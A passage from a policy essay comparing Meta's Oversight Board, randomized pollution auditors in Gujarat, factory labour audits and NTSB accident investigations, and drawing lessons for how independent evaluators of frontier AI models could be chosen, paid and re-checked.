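Some of the board's influence outlasted it because its report was public. When the Edmonton test began, EFF pointed out that Axon had paused face recognition over the board's concerns, and a newspaper commentator quoted by Biometric Update cited the board's conclusions to argue against the police. If the board's advice also led Axon to abandon a product in secret, critics cannot cite that advice, because the members agreed never to reveal it.

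## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews how the company moderates posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced it in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and false information around elections had badly damaged the company's reputation. The Board started taking cases in October 2020. Google and Axon could close or bypass their advisory boards at will, but Facebook gave the Oversight Board money that the company could not take back and the power to overrule its decisions on particular posts.

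### Members, money and two kinds of power

A trust holds the Oversight Board's funding. Meta, then called Facebook, put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Board said at the time that Meta could not reclaim its contributions and that the trust could spend them only on running the Board.

A charter published in 2019 governs the Board's membership. Facebook (now Meta) chose the first co-chairs, who then picked the other early members together with the company. Trustees formally appoint members for up to three terms of three years each. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions in cases. Meta therefore influenced who sat on the first Board, but it cannot dismiss members because it disagrees with their rulings.

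Users who have lost an appeal inside Meta can ask the Board to review the company's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta can refer cases too, and the Board chooses which to hear. Its ruling on the post is binding unless compliance would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, either in a case or in a policy advisory opinion that Meta requests. Meta must answer these recommendations publicly within 60 days, but it may refuse them. The Board has a right to this reply because Meta agreed to it, whereas some accident investigators have a similar right by law.

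One of the Board's first cases shows the difference between its two powers. Facebook had removed a post that called hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin effective against COVID-19. In January 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post and advised it to loosen its rules on COVID-19 misinformation, which would affect many other posts. Facebook restored the post but kept the rules, as Digital Watch reports in *Facebook rejects Oversight Board’s recommendation to ease COVID-19 policies*. According to Clegg (2021), in *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations*, Facebook obeyed all the first rulings immediately but promised action on only 11 of the 17 recommendations.

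Binding rulings are also rare. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the decisions were summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases where Meta had already reversed its original decision after the Board drew its attention to the post. By the end of 2024 the Board had decided roughly 140 cases in total.

Meta gave up little by making these rulings binding, because they cover the decisions it has the least reason to resist. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while changing its rules or automated systems can affect billions of users and cost it a lot of money.

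### What the 74% contains

By 18 August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It counts a recommendation as implemented only if Meta has published proof. The table shows the status of the recommendations on that date, based on the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), with percentages calculated from the report's figures.

| Status | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with proof | 60 | 19% |
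| Partly implemented, with proof | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 72 | 23% |

The Board's headline figure of 74% covered every row in the table except the last, although those four rows add up to about 77%. In a press release that Backer (2025) reproduces, the Board called the 74% an "implementation rate". In May 2026, Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* put the share that Meta had "ultimately implemented" at 75%. But Meta had proved full implementation for only 19%.

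That lower figure is a little unfair to Meta, which may yet finish the work in progress. Of the 226 recommendations on which Meta had either finished work or refused to act, it had proved that it fully or partly implemented 47%, claimed without proof to have implemented another 21%, and turned down or reframed 32%. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, gives the corresponding shares for December 2023 as 41%, 29% and 30%. The share turned down or reframed hardly changed, and much of the improvement may have come from Meta supplying better evidence for things it had already done.

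Meta keeps its own count of the Board's recommendations and had answered 326 by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The company calls a recommendation "complete" when it has done what it promised in its reply, which may be less than the Board asked for. For the first quarter of 2021, Facebook (2021) reported that it was implementing 14 of 18 recommendations in full or in part. At that time the Board only recorded whether Facebook had agreed to a recommendation and had no way to check whether Facebook carried it out.

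Neither Meta's count nor the Board's is independent, because Meta wants to look responsive and the Board wants to look influential. *Burden of Proof* is the most detailed account of how the Board checks Meta's claims, but its authors worked on those checks for the Board.

### Complete by whose test

To make checking easier, the Board began stating what would count as implementation. Meta sometimes declares a recommendation complete without passing the stated test.

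One example concerns CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what was spreading on Meta's platforms. When Meta replaced it, the Board asked the company to give former users quick access to the new tool. To show it had done so, Meta was to provide a full list of those users and evidence that at least 75% of them had received access within three weeks. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta reported no survey results and marked that recommendation complete too.

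The implementation rate also depends on what the Board asks for. Suppose the Board asks Meta to reword eight rules and change two automated systems, and Meta does all the rewording but refuses to change the systems. The rate is 80%. If the Board asks for two rewordings and eight system changes the next year, and Meta again does only the rewording, the rate falls to 20% even though Meta has been equally cooperative.

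The Board's data suggest that implementation is harder to confirm when the evidence is internal to Meta. In December 2023, changes to the wording of Meta's content policies made up 51% of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation. Changes to how Meta enforces those policies made up 29% of that group, but 47% of the recommendations still in progress. Anyone can check a policy change by reading the public rule, but to check whether an automated system now makes fewer mistakes, the Board needs internal data, which Meta is often reluctant to share.

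The Board also now tries to ask for only one change in each recommendation. This is sensible, because Meta misunderstood an early recommendation that made several requests and left its overall aim unclear. But if the Board splits a request into four easy changes and one hard one, Meta can refuse the hard one and still have accepted 80% of the recommendations. There is no evidence that the Board chooses easy targets to improve its figures, but it has an incentive to do so because it advertises those figures as evidence of its worth.

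### Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Two weeks later it asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the restriction because Trump's posts had praised people engaged in violence. But it refused to approve an indefinite suspension, which was not a penalty in Facebook's rules, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty and justify it.

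Facebook had referred its suspension of Trump to the Board, which left Facebook to decide how long the suspension should last. In June Facebook set it at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest. It let Trump return in early 2023. The binding ruling forced Facebook to replace an improvised punishment with a rule and a date for review. The Board was probably right not to set the length itself, because inventing a penalty would have relieved Facebook of the duty to have clear rules.

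In DeAngelo's terms, the Board could act on what it found, because it had power over Trump's account, but it could not compel Facebook to help it find more. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions. The Board particularly wanted to know whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts, and this was among the questions Facebook would not answer.

In Trump's case, the Board also recommended that Facebook publish how many profiles, pages and accounts it restricts in each region and country, and why. Meta closed this recommendation more than four years later, in its update for the second half of 2025, by pointing to reports that it publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Those reports, which the law requires, provide much of what the Board asked for, but only for EU member states, and Trump's case arose in the United States.

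### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate comments that add context to a post. Zuckerberg said earlier moderation had produced "too much censorship", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

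Meta did not ask the Board for an advisory opinion before adopting the new policy, and the charter did not require it to. Users can appeal against a decision on a post, but not against a new policy, so the Board had to respond through cases it was already hearing. In April it rebuked Meta for acting "hastily". It also overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain. Meta had to remove the posts, but it could treat everything the Board said about the new policy as advice.

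The Board asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and users in the global majority (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America), to reduce those risks, and to report every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate-speech policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility. About a year later, in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list updated on 5 June 2026, all of these requests still had that status, even the one to remove a single word. Meta had still met its duty to respond, because a response doesn't have to commit it to anything.

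In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for an opinion on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) summarises the opinion, which was published in March 2026. The Board advised Meta to exclude, or be very cautious about including, countries that are repressive, are in armed conflict, are approaching major elections or have a history of organised disinformation. It also doubted that the system could serve as Meta's main defence against misinformation, because notes appear late and few users see them. Posts that receive a note do not lose reach, and their authors are not penalised.

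Meta had asked the Board which factors should decide where and when to extend Community Notes, not whether to replace the fact-checkers. It could therefore have followed all of the Board's advice without revisiting its January 2025 decision to replace them. On 5 June it replied that it would implement the advice in part. In September it planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of the risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026).

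### Whether the Board mainly serves Meta

Critics have argued from the start that the Board lends Meta legitimacy without limiting its business. In their view, Meta can present its most contested decisions as independently reviewed, while the Board has no binding say over how the company ranks posts, sells advertising or staffs its moderation. Some of these critics formed a rival group in 2020, the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

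Meta's own conduct gives the critics some support. In a report for the company, Turner praises the Board as an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". Meta also controls part of the Board's agenda. In 2022 it asked the Board for an opinion on issues related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then withdrew the request after the Board had agreed, citing safety and security. The reason may have been genuine, but the Board could not insist on giving the opinion.

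The Board's defenders can point to rules that Meta changed. Meta once removed more posts for the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", than for any other single word, because it treated the word as praise whenever users applied it to people on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta ended this blanket ban after the Board gave its reasons in public. Among posts with more than 50,000 views, the Board's staff then found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024, though events in the Middle East could account for some of the increase.

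Meta also began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024, in response to the Board's recommendation in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. Since early 2025, it has let users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80% finished it. These figures come from Meta through the Board and measure use rather than benefit, but they are still good evidence that the Board's influence on Meta is more than symbolic.

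Both sides are right about different decisions. The Board has changed rules that Meta's leaders were willing to reconsider, and it probably helped that the Board's requests were public and Meta had to answer them publicly. The Board had much less effect on a policy that Zuckerberg had announced himself. Axon's board likewise had much less effect when the company's chief executive had committed himself to Taser drones. If Facebook hoped that the Board would keep legislators from acting, that failed in Europe. Under the Digital Services Act, the Board's trust has set up Appeals Centre Europe, which hears complaints about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*.

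### Funding and standing in 2026

The trust protects only the money already in it. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. One option under discussion was a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new organisation to do similar work for other platforms.

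On 28 May the Board announced that Meta would contribute another $13 million, enough to keep it running through 2028. According to the Board's annual report, Meta's previous commitment was a single contribution of $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, but CNA reported at least $30 million a year for three years. If CNA is right, the $13 million for the additional year is less than half of what Meta had been paying annually.

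The Board also has DeAngelo's problem, since its survival depends on a client that can decline to renew its funding. A recent reform may have brought the problem closer to the people who judge Meta. The co-chairs have joined the managers of the company that runs the Board, where they help decide its strategy and budget. The chair of the trust says the Board remains independent of Meta and its financial support. But the co-chairs, who put their names to criticism of Meta, now also have to plan for the possibility that it will stop paying.

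The Board has continued to criticize Meta so far. In a review of its first five years, it had admitted to "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, but its scope grew somewhat in 2026, when it began examining Meta's penalties against whole accounts. In June, days after the funding announcement, it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). It has made less progress toward working for other companies. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza offers to share the Board's lessons with AI developers but concedes that other companies have not yet accepted comparable scrutiny.

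In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, while he was running for re-election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical faults. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well its election safeguards work and to share the results. The Oversight Board (2026) said that four years after that election Meta still published counts of stored advertisements and removed accounts, but no figures showing whether its enforcement worked.

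## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the effect of who chooses and pays

The Oversight Board needs money from the company it judges, but nobody can observe how it would have ruled with a different funder. Four economists came close to that comparison with pollution auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Factories in one group chose and paid their own auditors, while the researchers chose and paid the auditors for a second group. Some auditors worked in both groups in the same year.

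### Auditors whom the factories hired

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates roughly 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the Board's inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to both the plant and the Board.

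*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists the scheme's formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor it caught filing false reports.

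The prices of audits suggest that these safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

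In DeAngelo's model, an auditor's other clients help keep it honest. In Gujarat, however, the other clients also wanted lenient reports, so a reputation for leniency could bring in business.

The Board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal check. An association of dye manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, and industry complained that the Board did nothing with them. The court refused, and TaxGuru quotes its order that the Board must not let the audit data "collect dust" in its archives.

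### The design of the experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on a two-year trial covering 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that they judged subject to the audit rule. By lot, 233 of these went into the treatment group and 240 stayed under the ordinary system as the control group. The researchers changed four things for the treatment group:

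1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. They had staff of independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants again at the same places, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check. The typical re-check came ten days after the audit.
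4. In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged these scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average, and a score of 1 meant that they were one standard deviation too high on average. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so the score mainly measured consistent bias. This was sensible because a plant's emissions can change in ten days, so even honest readings could differ.

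Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants. The researchers did not warn those plants' auditors, pass the readings to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

Misreporting was worst for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

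The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, while the colleges' readings did not. If plants had caused the cluster by cleaning up only as much as the law requires, the colleges would have found it too. The auditors reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found. This fits invented readings better than bribery alone, since an auditor who has measured nothing will find it safest to write down a number slightly under the limit.

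The table compares the two sets of readings. The figures in the second row are approximate because three of the four come from adding up the paper's regression estimates.

| | Control: auditors | Control: re-checks | Treatment: auditors | Treatment: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73.0% | 18.9% | 39.1% | 14.5% |
| Readings of all pollutants at or below the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

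Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The treatment cut this by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster of particulate readings shows.

The treatment changed how the same firms reported, so the result cannot be explained only by better auditors volunteering for it. Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The firms knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it truthfully depended on the terms of the job. This is a problem for rules based mainly on an auditor's past employers and shareholdings, such as AEF-1, because the same auditor's honesty can vary with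 the contract.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.211 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 43 milligrams per litre.

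Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Air pollution fell by only 0.053 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the fall in air and water pollutants at 28%. The paper's own figure is safer to quote, but it is somewhat fragile because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. It drops to 0.114 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations.

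The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is again within the range of chance. The plants that cleaned up seem to have been the dirtiest, and many will have remained above the limit afterwards.

How the Board enforced the limits probably explains this. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or had the plant's utilities cut off in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Owners therefore had little to fear from an honest audit unless their plant was far over the limit.

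The auditors could not punish anyone. Some plants changed their behaviour because the auditors gave better information to a regulator that could punish them. The experiment is good evidence that the terms of an auditor's work affect its honesty, but it does not show that honest audits change behaviour where nobody can impose a penalty. If anything, the results for moderately dirty plants suggest that they do not.

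### The effect of payment alone

The experiment supports the conclusion that auditors should not take money from those they audit, and people often cite it as proof. But it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because plants in the treatment group received all the changes together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a plant still chooses its auditor, paying auditors from a central pool will not stop it from choosing a lenient one. If an assigned auditor earns too little to cover the measurements, it may still invent the readings. Without re-checks, an auditor can easily take higher pay without doing the measurements, and accept a bribe from the plant as well.

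The study estimated that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, whereas the treatment paid only about 21,000 more than the ordinary market. In the short run, the average auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the numbers. Something besides the higher fee must have mattered, most likely the risk that the colleges would expose a false reading and the auditor would lose future work.

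There is some separate evidence on two parts of the treatment, pay for accuracy and surprise re-checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that treatment auditors reported rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for earlier trends. More tentative evidence suggests that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a recent surprise re-check of one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking an auditor's work matters at least as much as changing who pays the auditor.

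The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might later weaken, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in the first year, though the Board could legally close them for this. The researchers suspect that some especially dirty plants under the ordinary system were avoiding the audit.

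### From the trial to national rules

The Board adopted much of the design. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the Board's leaders approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, with random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. J-PAL says the plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. A fixed fee removes the chance to reward a favourable report, even if the plant still supplies the money.

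India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. They require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having financial or family ties to the companies they audit. But the rules also list audits assigned by a company among an auditor's tasks, and it is not clear how this fits with random assignment. They leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. An auditor has a right to enter the premises and see documents only when a government body has assigned the audit.

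If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Officials could therefore use their own measurements to correct a dishonest auditor's report, but a corrupt official could also overrule an honest auditor.

The larger problem may be a shortage of officials to act on the reports. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's board, told the outlet that the boards often had to rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the boards could impose damages themselves.

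### Factory labour audits

Clothing companies face a similar problem with working conditions at their suppliers. Many hire outside auditors to check factories, or accept a certificate the factory obtained. On 20 August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under the SA8000 standard. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that two inspectors had visited and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety.

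The factory burned on 11 September, trapping hundreds of workers. The *Q & A* (2012) from Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, puts the death toll at nearly 300. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* calls the fire the worst industrial fire in Pakistan's history.

Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If he is right, even a scrupulous auditor could have recorded extinguishers that were gone a day later. Paying the auditor differently would not have solved this, but an unannounced second visit might have. Gujarat's auditors also announced their visits, which gave plants a chance to run their filters just for that day.

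A false certificate can be worse than none. An article carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argues that neither the owners nor the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to make the building safer once it was certified. That overstates the case, since the owners had other reasons to prevent a fire. But a buyer that might have sent its own inspector could reasonably have thought the certificate made this unnecessary.

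One disaster cannot show how often audits fail or why. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for patterns in nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, according to their summary of the study. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

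The result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat, but payers were not assigned at random here. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, perhaps because they are better run and want a certificate to prove it. A returning team may also find fewer problems because the factory has fixed those it found the first time. The result on training is harder to explain in other ways. It concerns DeAngelo's first probability, the chance of discovering a problem, since a poorly trained auditor may overlook a locked exit even if they are independent.

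Reporting more violations is also only a first step. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (2016), by the same three researchers, starts from doubt about whether codes of conduct and monitoring raise labour standards at all, and looks for conditions under which they are more often associated with improvement.

Raji and colleagues cite similar evidence from vehicle inspections, where owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and avoid stations that have failed their cars. The evidence on rotating auditors is more mixed. Companies corrected their published accounts more often in the two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that a fresh look helps. But a new auditor has to rebuild the knowledge of the company that its predecessor had.

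### With only a few competent evaluators

Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund should pay them. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the trial's first year, but very few organisations can examine a frontier model for sabotage, and even fewer can examine one for biological weapons.

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy because it does not depend on the number of evaluators. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a fund they do not control. METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, so it would gain less from this than a commercial evaluator, but the fund could also pay for METR's computing and model use. The fund has to pay enough to cover the work. An evaluator with money for two weeks of testing when the job needs two months is in much the same position as an auditor paid 24,000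 rupees for an audit that costs 40,000.

Random assignment could work even with a small pool of evaluators. Suppose three are competent to examine a certain risk. If the developer chooses among them, each has a reason to please it. A lottery would give each a one-in-three chance of the next assignment, whatever it wrote in its last report, so being lenient would not help it win work. Two evaluators would be enough, provided that the developer could not reject the one drawn, since a veto would again give them a reason to avoid offending it.

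Reassigning evaluators by lottery loses the expertise they have built up on a developer. If an evaluator needs two months to learn a developer's systems, it loses half of a four-month assignment but only a twelfth of a two-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for this reason where auditors have much to learn about a client. The factory audits give reason not to let the same people return indefinitely, so the lottery might assign an organisation for two or three years, with the organisation changing its team leader during that time. Developers would also object that a lottery sends evaluators who know one company's trade secrets to its rivals. This objection is serious, and longer assignments only partly meet it.

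An AI evaluator's work is harder to re-check than a pollution auditor's, because an engineer can put a second probe in a chimney but no instrument measures the safety of a model. A second team can still repeat some of the work by running the same test on a stored copy of the model or rereading a random fifth of the transcripts. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI similarly repeated METR's sampling of the agents' message board with a larger sample. But a second team cannot measure whether METR was right to call a risk of catastrophe low. Two honest evaluators may disagree about that, and it would not be acceptable to settle the question by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

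The re-checkers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study, so they were not competing with the auditors for those clients. If the few leading AI evaluators re-checked one another, they might all be lenient because each would know that others would later re-check its own work. University researchers or a government institute such as AISI would be better suited to re-checking, at least for the repeatable tests.

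Paying auditors for accuracy is the part of the Gujarat scheme least worth copying. It worked there because the colleges' readings were close to the truth. Without a reference that reliable, the fund would have to pay evaluators for agreeing with the re-checker, and an evaluator that found something new and alarming would lose money by reporting it.

All of this requires developers to give up the choice of who examines them. The regulator made Gujarat's plants give it up, under an audit scheme that a court had already imposed. 3ie says that industry, the auditors and the Board had all agreed beforehand that the old system was not working. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and neither has proposed letting anyone else choose them.

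## Accident investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency run by five members, investigates airliner crashes in the United States. Congress gave it that job, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer chooses the investigator. According to NTSB guidance for participants, the agency must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water.

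### Powers and their limits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends what to do about it. Airways Magazine's *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out that the NTSB cannot order the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an airline or a manufacturer to follow a recommendation. The NTSB also cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the rules of civil aviation, certifies aircraft and airlines, and runs air traffic control.

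The Board has much stronger powers to investigate. Investigators can enter the accident site, inspect and test the wreckage, and examine records, and the Board can subpoena witnesses and documents. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* quote a broad authority to "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation", and Congress explicitly added electronic records in 2018. An airline therefore can't hand over only some of its maintenance logs and leave investigators to ask for the rest, as METR had to do with OpenAI's transcripts.

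The law also requires the Secretary of Transportation to tell the Board in writing, within 90 days, whether the department intends to adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens this deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department intends to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board puts every recommendation and reply in a free public database. Each year the Secretary must also report to Congress on recommendations about airline operations that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and explain any missed deadlines.

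The law sets the Secretary's duty to respond, so only Congress can remove it, whereas Meta's duty to answer its Oversight Board rests on Meta's own promise. But the Secretary can comply by rejecting every recommendation, as long as the rejections arrive on time and give reasons. The duty works mainly through embarrassment, because anyone can look up those reasons after the next crash. It covers only the Secretary, so an airline or manufacturer that receives a recommendation has no such deadline.

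### From the crash site to the vote

Suppose an engine breaks apart on take-off and the aircraft crashes beyond the runway. NTSB investigators travel to the site, and the five Board members take turns going with them as spokesperson. The investigators form groups to study different parts of the accident and bring in specialists from the organisations that know the equipment best.

This arrangement is called the party system. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB selects the others for the expertise it needs (NTSB, 2024). In this case the NTSB would probably want the airline and the makers of the engine and the aircraft. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties may send only people with useful technical knowledge and may not send anyone in a legal or litigation position. These people report to the NTSB while they serve.

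The head of each group writes a factual report, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public docket. NTSB staff then analyse the evidence and draft the final report without the parties. A party may still propose its own findings and recommendations, but these go into the public docket too.

For a major accident, the Board members debate the draft at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the text. The Board has delegated approval of some reports to office directors, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

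### Engineers with an interest in the answer

The engine maker's specialist may recognise at a glance that a blade broke in an unusual way. The Board could hardly employ a specialist like this for every engine in service. But if the blade was defective, the specialist's employer may face lawsuits and lost orders.

In DeAngelo's terms, the parties make the Board more likely to discover the cause, and excluding them from the analysis makes it more likely to report the cause honestly. But a party's specialist can still influence the result earlier by not mentioning an old test that went badly. Having several parties in the group helps because each has a reason to correct the others. The airline would rather blame the engine, and the engine maker would rather blame the airline's maintenance. This check fails when all of them would be content to blame someone outside the group.

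Jim Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, asked for an outside review of the agency's work. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that may damage an investigation's integrity or appear to, and favored strengthening the system over abolishing it. It also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the Board's ability to lead investigations. The two problems are connected because investigators who cannot test a part themselves have to rely more on the company that made it.

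The Board also controls what parties may say in public. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 Max 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, and Boeing became a party to the investigation. A Boeing executive later gave journalists investigative information and analysed facts already released. The Board told The Air Current that the agreement Boeing had signed prohibited both. In AI evaluation, by contrast, the confidentiality agreement usually lets the developer decide what the evaluator may reveal.

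### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The Board adopted its final report a year later, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, which it determined had caused the accident by letting helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from aeroplanes (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The FAA had also failed to review its data and to act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. The FAA was a party to the investigation, as it always is, so the party system evidently does not stop the NTSB from blaming a participant.

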